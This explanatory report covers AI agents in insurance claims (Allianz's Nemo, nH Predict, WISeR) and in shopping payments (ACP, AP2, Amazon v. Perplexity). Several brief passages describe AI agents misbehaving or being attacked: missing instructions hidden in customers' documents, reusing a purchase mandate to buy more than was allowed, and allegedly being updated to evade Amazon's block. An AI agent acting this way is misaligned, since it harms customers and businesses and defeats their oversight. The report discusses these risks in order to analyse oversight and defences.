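All of these figures depend on one person knowing what a whole organisation is doing, which is difficult at a company with 50,000 employees. In interviews, Deloitte heard of AI models that had gone into use without formal oversight, and one AI leader discovered that the company had no clear inventory of the tools and models it was running. Even an honest respondent in that position can't answer any of these surveys accurately.

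AI developers' records are a useful check because they show what agents do. In the Anthropic study of tool calls, nearly half were for software engineering, which fits McKinsey's finding that technology companies and their programmers are furthest ahead. But a retailer with one agent that answers staff questions and a software company with a thousand coding agents each count once in McKinsey's survey, while the software company could have a thousand times as many tool calls in a developer's records. The records are therefore better evidence of the kinds of work agents do than of how many companies in a sector have adopted them.

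National statistics offices sample from business registers, so they include small firms that consultancies rarely reach. But the regular business surveys by the US Census Bureau and the UK's Office for National Statistics mainly cover AI in general, so they don't help much in comparing sectors' use of agents.

### Which sector differences have support

The technology industry is ahead in several surveys. It leads in both editions of McKinsey's survey. In KPMG's, technology, media and telecoms together have the highest share of organisations developing multi-agent systems (21%), and in Deloitte's, respondents from the same group have the highest expectations.

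The evidence that healthcare is behind in adopting agents is mixed. It has the lowest figure of the four sectors in McKinsey's 2026 chart and in KPMG's, though by margins that could be chance, and it is well behind finance and insurance in the PYMNTS survey, which covered AI generally. But healthcare ranked high in McKinsey's 2025 edition. In McKinsey's 2026 results, 39% of healthcare respondents said their organisations had decided against buying software because they could build it themselves with coding agents, second only to technology and compared with 19% in insurance. Healthcare organisations may be slower to use agents in patient care than to build their own software with them, but none of these surveys separates clinical from administrative work well enough to test this.

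The surveys support high expectations for insurance, but none shows insurers ahead in using agents across most functions. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, insurers were among the three groups most likely to expect to increase AI investment. In the PYMNTS survey, 85% of finance and insurance firms planned to raise their AI budgets, compared with 60% of healthcare firms. The only evidence here that retailers concentrate on marketing and manufacturers on production is McKinsey's chart.

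Aerospace and defence has the least evidence of the four sectors. McKinsey surveyed 105 people in advanced manufacturing, which includes electronics, aerospace, cars and semiconductors, but doesn't publish the aerospace answers separately. If the respondents were split evenly, about 26 would work in aerospace. An aerospace company may be well above or below the average for advanced manufacturing.

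The surveys' industry comparisons don't cover the armed forces. McKinsey's chart of agent use by industry could count a fighter aircraft maker that uses agents to order parts under manufacturing, but it has no public-sector column for an air force that uses them to plan sorties. KPMG's eight sectors don't include government. Deloitte surveyed government and public services but left them out of its industry comparison because the sample was small and concentrated in the US.

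## Insurance: agents that process claims

An insurance claim is a request for money under a written contract. Before paying, an insurer has to check that the policy was in force, that it covers this kind of loss, that the loss happened and that the amount is right. This work suits an agent unusually well because a large insurer makes these checks many thousands of times a year, on similar documents and by written rules. The insurer can test an agent on old claims by comparing its decisions with those of staff. It can also measure the savings easily, since it already tracks staff costs and waiting times. After a storm, claims can arrive far faster than an insurer can hire people to handle them.

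Even so, few insurers had agents at scale in 2025. The 10% figure for banks and insurers comes from Capgemini's *World Cloud Report* (2025), which draws on a survey of 1,100 leaders of financial firms in 14 markets in June and July 2025. Capgemini's *World Cloud Report for Financial Services 2026* (2026), a slide presentation of the results, shows agents at scale for 40 of the 472 insurance respondents (8.5%) and 64 of the 628 banking respondents (10.2%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

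Capgemini reports that, of the 40, 70% use agents at scale for customer service, 68% for underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) and 65% for claims processing. The claims figure represents 26 respondents, or 5.5% of the 472. Others may have had claims agents in pilots.

Many firms were preparing to supervise AI agents before they had deployed them at scale. According to Digital Watch's *Banks and insurers pivot to AI agents at scale, Capgemini finds*, 48% of institutions were creating roles for human supervisors. The protection these supervisors provide depends on what information they see, how long they have to review it and what happens when they disagree with the system.

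### Project Nemo and a fridge of spoiled food

The German insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025, after less than 100 days of work. Nemo handles claims of up to 500 Australian dollars (AUD) for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an imaginary customer, Laura, who loses AUD 250 worth of food in a 20-hour power cut in Adelaide and files a claim online. Seven agents then work on her claim. The last column of the table gives an invented example of what could go wrong at each step.

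| Agent | What it does with Laura's claim | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Starts the workflow | Leaves out a check |
| Cyber | Oversees data security | Misses an instruction hidden in a customer's document |
| Coverage | Verifies that her policy covers spoiled food | Reads an old version of the policy |
| Weather | Confirms that a weather event matches the claim | Looks up the wrong suburb |
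| Fraud | Checks for signs of fraud | Flags two honest neighbours with similar shopping |
| Payout | Works out the amount and reports it to the planner | Counts a receipt twice |
| Audit | Reviews the process and summarises the agents' decisions | Repeats an earlier mistake in the summary |

The audit agent passes its summary to a claims handler, who decides on payment. Allianz says the claim reaches the handler less than five minutes after Laura files it. The company also says overall processing and settlement time fell by 80%, but it has given different figures for how long such claims used to take. Its earlier account says "four days or more". Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, from March 2026, says the time fell from around seven days to less than one.

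Claims still take hours, or up to a day, so most of that time must pass after the agents have finished, while the claim waits for a handler or the payment goes through. Faster agents would therefore save little time. To process claims faster, an insurer would have to shorten the wait for a handler or the time the handler spends on each claim.

Allianz's descriptions of the claims handler's role are not entirely clear. It earlier stated that "payout decisions are never automated". In March 2026, it wrote that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers and that staff are trained to challenge the AI's recommendations. The two descriptions are compatible, but the later one would also fit a system that sent only likely refusals to a person. In the March 2026 description, Allianz also defines human-in-the-loop oversight as designated people who monitor the system and can intervene,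 which most engineers would call human monitoring rather than approval.

Allianz doesn't specify whether the handler approves a claim with one click that releases the payment or has to enter the payment separately. If one click is enough, Nemo is an agent working under human approval. If the handler has to enter the payment, Nemo is closer to an assistant for that last step, and the handler has a better chance of noticing a wrong amount.

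Allianz allows more autonomy in German pet insurance. In 2025, it processed 49.7% of those claims with no person involved. Software extracts the text of a vet's invoice, AI models check details such as the date and policy number against the policy, and uncertain cases go to staff. The system Allianz describes follows a fixed sequence of checks, so it is closer to ordinary automation than to an agent that plans its steps. But unlike Nemo as described earlier, it can settle a claim without anyone's approval.

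All of this comes from Allianz, which doesn't give Nemo's error rate, the number of claims it has handled or how often handlers overrule it. The published evidence supports the claim that Nemo is fast but doesn't show whether its decisions are right. Nemo may also be less established than "launched" suggests. When Allianz Australia (2026) announced an innovation award in April 2026, it described Nemo as "piloted in Australia" and wrote of its "potential" to reduce settlement times.

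### What a reviewer catches

Suppose a system like Nemo handles 10,000 claims after a storm and recommends the wrong decision on 2% of them, or 200. A reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong ones stops 120, and 80 errors remain. One who catches 20% stops 40, and 160 remain. For N claims, an error rate e and a catch rate c,

errors left = N × e × (1 − c)

This assumes that the reviewer never overrules a correct decision. With the AUD 500 limit, even 160 mistaken payments would cost the insurer at most AUD 80,000. A customer whose claim the insurer wrongly refuses also loses at most AUD 500, but may be less able to afford it.

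The table adds two cases with better agents.

| Agent's error rate | Reviewer's catch rate | Decisions overruled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| 2% | 20% | 40 | 160 |
| 1% | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| 0.67% | 60% | 40 | 27 |

When an insurer's agent makes fewer errors, its reviewers may pay less attention and catch a smaller share of them. If the agent's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, but the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 20%, just as many errors get through as before.

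The insurer may not notice, because it records only how often reviewers overrule the agent. Forty overruled decisions could come from a poor agent and an inattentive reviewer who missed 160 errors, or from a good agent and an attentive reviewer who missed 27. A low overrule rate therefore isn't evidence that the system is accurate.

### Why the catch rate falls

Wrong recommendations are hard to look for because they are rare. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer sees 49 correct recommendations for every wrong one, and each correct one increases automation bias. Agents also take over the routine checks through which handlers used to learn what an ordinary claim looks like.

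A reviewer who reads only the summary can miss an earlier agent's mistake. If the weather agent looked up the wrong suburb, the audit agent may report that no storm matches the claim, and the refusal will look reasonable. To catch the error, the reviewer has to open the original claim and look up the weather, which is most of the work the agents were supposed to save.

Reviewers have the least time when the system is most useful, such as after a storm. Reviewing 10,000 claims takes 500 hours at three minutes each, but about 83 hours at 30 seconds each. With complex claims for damaged houses also waiting, a manager has a strong reason to prefer the shorter reviews.

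Disagreeing with the system also usually takes more effort than agreeing. Accepting a recommendation may take one click, while overruling it may require a written reason and a conversation with a supervisor. If the insurer measures reviewers by how closely their decisions match the system's, they have a personal reason to agree.

If an insurer tests its reviewers with 50 planted errors and they find 30, their true catch rate is probably between about 46% and 72%. That is precise enough to show whether the review is more than a formality. The insurer can also give a sample of claims to handlers who don't see the agents' recommendations, then compare the decisions.

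Allianz says its management dashboards compare AI outputs with actual claim outcomes to detect deviations early. This could be a strong check, depending on what counts as an outcome. If the outcome is the decision a handler makes just after reading the AI's recommendation, the dashboards would show no deviations for a handler who always agreed, even when the AI was wrong.

### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

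Disputes over health coverage in the US offer some evidence of how useful human review is when a system has shaped the decision. The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. nH Predict is a predictive tool, not an agent. It compares a patient with past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. It doesn't contact anyone or change records, but staff use its estimates to manage care that an insurer pays for.

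The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Gene Lokken fractured his leg and ankle in 2022, at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action, filed in November 2023, which alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse coverage.

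UnitedHealth denies this. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve coverage but can't refuse it. The company says that if they can't establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all doctors, who review the patient's records individually and don't rely on nH Predict. A spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, told Becker’s that the tool is a guide for planning care and that the lawsuit has no merit (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

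Even on UnitedHealth's account, nH Predict could affect who loses coverage. The company says that coordinators use the tool to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs the facility, but that their clinical judgement decides the dates. If the tool predicts a 17-day stay for a patient who needs 30 days, an early review gives the insurer an extra opportunity to end coverage. A doctor could then decide the case without seeing the prediction that led to the review.

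The plaintiffs' case would be stronger if managers expected staff to follow the estimate. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by STAT, a health news outlet, that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it would leave almost no room for clinical judgement. An average across many patients would leave more, but a coordinator who extended one stay would still need to shorten others.

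The most widely repeated figure about nH Predict, a "90% error rate", comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% is therefore the success rate of appeals. If 100,000 patients lost coverage, 200 would appeal and 180 would win, while the other 99,800 decisions would go untested. The share of all denials that were wrong could be far lower than 90%, since patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and an insurer may reverse a decision because the facility sends better records.

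The low number of appeals also doesn't show that the other decisions were right, because patients who have just left hospital may be too ill to contest a refusal or may not know that they can. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites an October 2024 report in which a US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures along with the tool, so the increase can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

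No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, how the company's AI review board oversaw it, and how naviHealth assessed and paid relevant staff. The company does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data.

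The documents could settle the question about targets, but not soon. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. By August 2026, the plaintiffs were also arguing that members overpaid for plans that didn't deliver the promised review, and were opposing UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a defence that restricts lawsuits over prices on file with a regulator (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

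Humana, another naviHealth client, is defending a class action over the same tool. Cigna is defending one over a system called PxDx. The complaint alleges that PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If so, the doctors must have caught almost none of the system's errors, because nobody can read a medical file in a second.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, started a similar six-year programme in which software assesses a request and a clinician confirms any refusal. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) operates in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers traditional Medicare, where doctors have rarely needed permission before treating a patient. For certain services, such as steroid injections for back pain,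 doctors must now request prior authorization, meaning approval in advance, or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays.

Six companies, one in each state, use AI and machine learning to assess the requests against Medicare's coverage rules. From CMS's description, these are screening and review tools rather than agents. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, CMS says that AI doesn't make the final decision not to pay, and that a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay. CMS also excludes emergency care and leaves the coverage rules unchanged.

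The government has good reason to look closely at some of these services. Average Medicare spending on each use of a skin substitute, a product for treating wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, and skin substitutes accounted for 83% of spending on the services in WISeR. Prior authorization could save a lot of money here without harming anyone.

The companies' pay is harder to defend. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, found that CMS calculates this pay from requests "that did not result in a paid claim". *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an advocacy article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, puts the companies' share at up to 25% of the savings and says CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

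CMS takes back a company's payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, but this safeguard works only when patients appeal. In Medicare Advantage, they appeal about 12% of denials. If the rate were the same in WISeR, a company that wrongly refused a $1,000 procedure would earn up to $250 and keep it at least 88% of the time. At the top rate, that averages at least $220 per wrongful refusal. The company may still refuse only what it should, but the payment scheme does little to encourage that.

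The programme has reduced treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. Relative to the rest of the country, steroid injections into the spine fell by 15% in the six states in the first six months, and use of the other services fell by 19.5%. Neprash said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because having to ask permission can discourage treatment even if people handle every request.

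There is better evidence of delay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the programme. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. The foundation is a critic and a litigant, but the records include CMS's own complaints. Hanson reports that between January and March the agency challenged four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. Clinicians were supposed to review every denial, so their involvement didn't by itself prevent the patterns that CMS challenged.

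Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington state, had back pain so severe that he couldn't walk. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Virtix Health, which reviews requests there, refused his steroid injection after three weeks and that he waited another four for approval. He eventually got the treatment, so a count of final decisions would record a success and would not show the seven-week wait.

Critics cited in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* argue that clinician review can't overcome automation bias, especially when clinicians have heavy workloads. The published evidence doesn't settle whether they are right. The letters cover only the first three months, when some failures may have been start-up problems. To test the criticism, CMS would need to publish how long clinicians spend on each case, how often they overrule the software and how often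 independent clinicians agree with them. Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). CMS is continuing the programme and reportedly plans to extend it to cancer care and MRI scans.

### Discrimination that no single file shows

A reviewer may catch a wrong amount or a misread policy by looking closely at one claim. Unfair discrimination is harder to catch because the evidence is usually in a pattern across many claims. Insurers can lawfully treat customers differently when their risks differ, for example by charging more to insure a house on a flood plain. But two customers with the same policy and the same loss should get the same treatment, whatever their ethnicity.

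A claims agent could break this rule without using ethnicity. Suppose a weather agent relies on weather stations, which are sparse in remote parts of Australia. It would more often fail to confirm real storms there, and so recommend refusing more claims. Aboriginal people make up a larger share of the population in remote areas than in cities, so the errors would affect them disproportionately. Each refusal would have a plausible reason, "no matching weather event", and the reviewer would have no cause to think about ethnicity.

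To find out whether it refuses one group's claims more often than another's, an insurer has to compare a lot of similar claims from each group. If it refuses 40 of 1,000 claims from one group and 60 of 1,000 similar claims from another, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 20. If it refuses four of 100 and six of 100, the gap means nothing, because chance alone would produce one at least that large more often than not. Many insurers also don't record customers' ethnicity, so they may have to estimate it from names or addresses, which introduces errors.

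Comparing refusal rates can also miss unfair treatment. If a fraud agent wrongly flags more claims from one group but reviewers eventually pay them all, the refusal rates would be equal even though that group waited weeks longer and answered more questions. Allianz lists non-discrimination among its principles for AI and says it identifies, prevents and corrects bias in data and in the use of AI, but it doesn't say which comparisons it makes or give their results.

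### What insurance supervisors ask for

In the US, the states regulate most insurance. Their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. The bulletin takes effect only in states that issue it, and roughly half have done so. It states that existing laws against unfair discrimination and unfair claims practices apply when AI makes or supports a decision. Under the bulletin, regulators also expect each insurer to keep a written programme for governing AI, which they can ask to see. The programme should cover matters such as testing, internal audit and outside suppliers.

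The bulletin lets insurers match their controls to the risk, which is judged partly by how much people are involved in the final decision. That is sensible if those people catch errors. But an insurer whose reviewers catch 20% of errors could claim the same human involvement as one whose reviewers catch 60%, even though the calculation above suggests that the first insurer would let through twice as many.

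The NAIC's later evaluation tool should give regulators more to examine. They drafted it in 2025 for a pilot in a group of states in 2026. Its questionnaires cover how widely an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, how its high-risk systems work and what data those systems use. The answers could reveal that an insurer has never compared refusals between groups, but regulators would still have to ask for the comparison.

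The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance supervisor, published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. It covers insurers' AI systems that the EU AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, which would generally include claims agents. The opinion explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI. EIOPA expects insurers to take measures proportionate to the risk in areas including fairness, data, record-keeping, explanation, human oversight, accuracy and security.

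The two documents are a fair guide to what supervisors ask of an insurer that wants to use a claims agent in the US or the EU, but neither directly governs the three main cases in this section. Nemo handles claims in Australia. Federal rules largely displace state regulation of Medicare Advantage, and they also apply to WISeR.

Both are broad enough to cover agents, but they are better suited to systems that predict or recommend than to systems that act. They focus on sound data, accurate and fair results, and having someone accountable for the decision. An agent that can pay claims also needs a payment limit enforced by separate software, a record of every tool call, protection against instructions hidden in customers' documents, and a way to stop it before the next payment goes out. An insurer could include all of these controls in its written programme, but the guidance leaves the details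 to the insurer.

Supervisors would also need to test such agents together. Suppose that each of Nemo's coverage, weather, fraud, payout and audit agents is right 99% of the time. Each might look satisfactory when tested alone, but if their errors are independent, about 5% of claims would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99⁵). Customers would then depend heavily on the reviewer to catch these mistakes, so a supervisor should ask the insurer what share its reviewers catch and how it measured that share.

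## Retail: agents that shop and pay

Unlike a claims agent, which works for the insurer that runs it, a shopping agent should work for the customer. But it spends the customer's money in somebody else's shop and runs on a third party's software. If it buys the wrong thing, the customer, the shop and the software company can each plausibly blame another. Two published standards address part of this problem by recording what the customer agreed to. The payments company Stripe created one, ACP, with OpenAI and Meta, according to its *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. Google introduced the other, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

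### Buying a kettle in a chat

Suppose a customer asks ChatGPT for a quiet kettle that costs under £50 and will arrive by Friday. ChatGPT suggests several, she picks one, and ChatGPT opens a checkout session with the shop. In OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, this session is a shared record of the items, the delivery and the payment. If she changes something, the shop's software returns the options now available and any errors. The order goes ahead only when she clicks "Buy".

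OpenAI then asks the shop's payment company for a token, a code that stands in for her card. OpenAI's *Key concepts* says the request includes a maximum charge and an expiry time based on what she selected, and its *Delegated Payment Spec* limits the token to a single use. OpenAI passes the token to the shop, which can still decline the order. If the shop accepts, it takes the payment, ships the kettle and handles any complaint. The shop, not OpenAI, is the merchant of record, the business that makes the sale and is responsible for the payment.

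If the payment company enforces a £45 maximum, a fault in ChatGPT or at the shop cannot turn this into a £450 purchase. The customer's click also counts as human approval in the strict sense.

### Buying a kettle overnight

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also covers purchases that an agent makes while the customer is away. It relies on mandates, which are signed digital records of what a customer has allowed an agent to buy. The shop receives a Checkout Mandate covering the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive a linked Payment Mandate covering the money. Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce* describes an earlier scheme, with an Intent Mandate for the request and a Cart Mandate for the final purchase.

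An overnight purchase of the kettle could go like this:

1. The agent drafts limits, such as one kettle, at most £50, delivered by Friday.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model, shows the customer these limits, and she signs them. The signed limits are "open" mandates, and they name the digital key that the agent will use.
3. The agent finds a kettle for £45, and the shop sends it a signed copy of the order.
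4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key.
5. The company that holds her card details checks the payment against the limits and releases a payment credential.
6. The shop checks the order against the limits and takes the payment.

The closed mandates contain a hash of the order, a short code that changes if anyone alters the order. A shop therefore can't raise the price to £48 after the agent has signed, even though £48 is within the limit. AP2 requires ordinary code to check this, even at companies that use language models for the rest of the transaction.

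### What the mandate proves

Suppose the kettle arrives on Thursday and is a stove-top model with a loud whistle. The purchase passed every check because the signatures were valid, the price was under £50 and the delivery was on time. The shopper had asked for a quiet kettle, but the limits didn't include that requirement.

| What someone might ask afterwards | Does the mandate settle it? |
|---|---|
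| Did the customer authorise this agent? | Yes, if the signature is hers |
| Was the order within her limits? | Yes, for limits that software can check |
| Did anyone change the order after the agent signed? | Yes |
| Did she read the limits before signing? | No |
| Did the agent understand what she wanted? | No |
| Was the shop's description accurate? | No |
| Could the agent have found a better kettle? | No |

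AP2 aims to assure merchants that an agent's request reflects the user's true intent, without errors or hallucinations, but its mandates only partly achieve this. The agent drafts the mandates after working out what the customer wants, and AP2 does not specify how it should work that out. If the agent misunderstands the customer and she signs the draft without reading it closely, the mandate records the misunderstanding as her instruction.

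More detailed limits would help only in some cases. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit, but they have to define a format for each one and a procedure for software to evaluate it. This is easy to do for a price. For "quiet", the order would need something like a noise level in decibels, and the shop would probably supply that figure.

AP2 also lets verifiers accept mandates from approved agent providers without the customer's signature. The proof is then only as reliable as the provider's own record of what the customer agreed to.

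Another gap is that an agent could use the same permission twice. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, since it could otherwise buy five kettles with permission for one. But this rule relies on the agent to follow it, and AP2's designers treat the agent as a potential attacker. A shop can see only its own orders, so it can't tell whether the agent has already bought a kettle elsewhere. The company that holds the card details is better able to detect this, but it would need to keep count of the purchases made under each mandate.

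### From the wrong kettle to a refund

Neither standard guarantees the customer a refund. Under ACP, the shop handles returns as it would for any other order and decides whether to give a refund. Stripe lists refunds among the updates that a shop can send to the agent, so the customer can ask the agent about the status of hers.

With AP2, the shop and the payment companies can combine the mandates and their receipts as evidence. This protects a shop well against a customer who falsely claims she never authorised the purchase. It may also protect the shop against the customer with the whistling kettle, whose signed limits didn't cover noise. To show that the agent was at fault, she would need her original request and the agent's record of how it turned the request into limits. AP2 doesn't require anyone to keep these, and it leaves the procedure for resolving disputes to others.

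Online buyers in the UK can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, although they may have to pay the return postage. If an agent orders the wrong kettle, the buyer can therefore often return it without arguing about the purchase. This right doesn't generally cover a concert ticket for a particular date or a cake with the wrong name on it.

### What OpenAI withdrew and what it launched

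In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, its first attempt at selling inside ChatGPT and the service that ACP originally supported. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped it as a standalone product in March 2026 and turned to helping people find products.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there* cites Shopify's president as saying that only about a dozen of the company's millions of merchants were selling through AI tools. OpenAI had to connect each retailer individually, and as of February it still had no system for collecting US state sales taxes.

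Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout from November 2025. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that shoppers were about a third as likely to buy in the chat as those who clicked through to Walmart's website. People who click through may already be keener to buy, so the checkout may not account for the whole gap. Walmart says customers feared that five separate purchases would arrive in five boxes when they wanted one, an explanation repeated in Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*.

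Modern Retail concludes that shoppers aren't ready to hand checkout to an agent. Instant Checkout is weak evidence for this, because customers still chose the item and clicked "Buy" themselves. They turned down a particular checkout that handled only one item at a time.

OpenAI discontinued its checkout service, but shops now use the protocol behind it, ACP, to feed product catalogues into ChatGPT. OpenAI and Stripe said they would extend ACP to purchases in partners' apps. On 11 November 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) described OpenAI's new business tools as a further step towards discovery. Two days later, OpenAI returned to payments with a wallet for ChatGPT. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), eligible US subscribers can link their credit cards to agents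 and approve each transaction with a biometric check such as a fingerprint or face scan.

| Service | Position in late 2026 | Who completes the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Instant Checkout | Withdrawn as a standalone service in March | Customer, by clicking "Buy" in the chat |
| Walmart's Sparky inside ChatGPT | Launched in March | Customer, in Walmart's own system |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Launched in November for eligible US subscribers | Agent, after biometric approval |
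| Perplexity's Comet | Available, with a lawsuit from Amazon under way | Agent, in the customer's account |
| Meta's Muse | Launched in September, blocked by Amazon | Agent, in the customer's account |

### Amazon v. Perplexity

ACP and AP2 are both designed for shops that want to sell to agents. Amazon has tried to block several companies' agents, and its lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, tests whether it can block an agent that a customer has asked to shop there.

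Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent that can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. While it shops, it sends screenshots of the pages to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The dispute is mainly about the agent not identifying itself to Amazon as an agent. Browsers normally identify themselves to a website with a short line of text, and if that line had disclosed the agent, Amazon could have blocked it.

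Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before and after the launch that Perplexity's agents couldn't use its store. In November 2025 it sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises the complaint, in which Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly disguised the agent.

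Amazon argued that a customer can't give others access to Amazon's computers. It relied on a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, about Power Ventures, a company that had logged into Facebook with passwords shared by users. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held Facebook could revoke the company's access despite the users' consent. Amazon also argued that Comet's agent acts autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so its visits to the store are Perplexity's visits.

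Perplexity compared its agent to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at checkout without anyone accusing Apple of accessing the retailer's website. It also argued that the agent has no intent beyond the user's instructions, and that Perplexity's own computers never contact Amazon's.

The companies also disagreed about whether the agent harmed customers. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that the agent didn't offer customers the option to add items to an existing delivery, and that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details. Perplexity replied that login details stay on the user's own device and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Both companies had commercial reasons for their claims. An agent doesn't look at advertisements, and Amazon was developing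 its own shopping agents.

A district judge, who called the case close, sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to stop using its shopping agent in Amazon's store while the case continued (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold about a week later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and cancelled it on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* describes the August ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

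The ruling depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the court that the customer does, using the agent as a tool. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access without authorization, and an agent isn't a person. The court also found that Perplexity itself had not accessed the computers by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The judges added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity gain access. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon's own expert, according to Perplexity, couldn't fully reproduce the security risks, and the one example involving a shopping site didn't involve Amazon.

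The court didn't decide whether a customer's permission is enough to authorize an agent's access to a shop's computers, because it found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all. Smith also noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A customer who sends an agent to the store may therefore be breaking her own contract with Amazon, even if she isn't helping anyone hack it.

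Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then turned to contract law, filing an amended complaint on 21 September. It had begun to block Meta's new agent, Muse, the evening before (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed".

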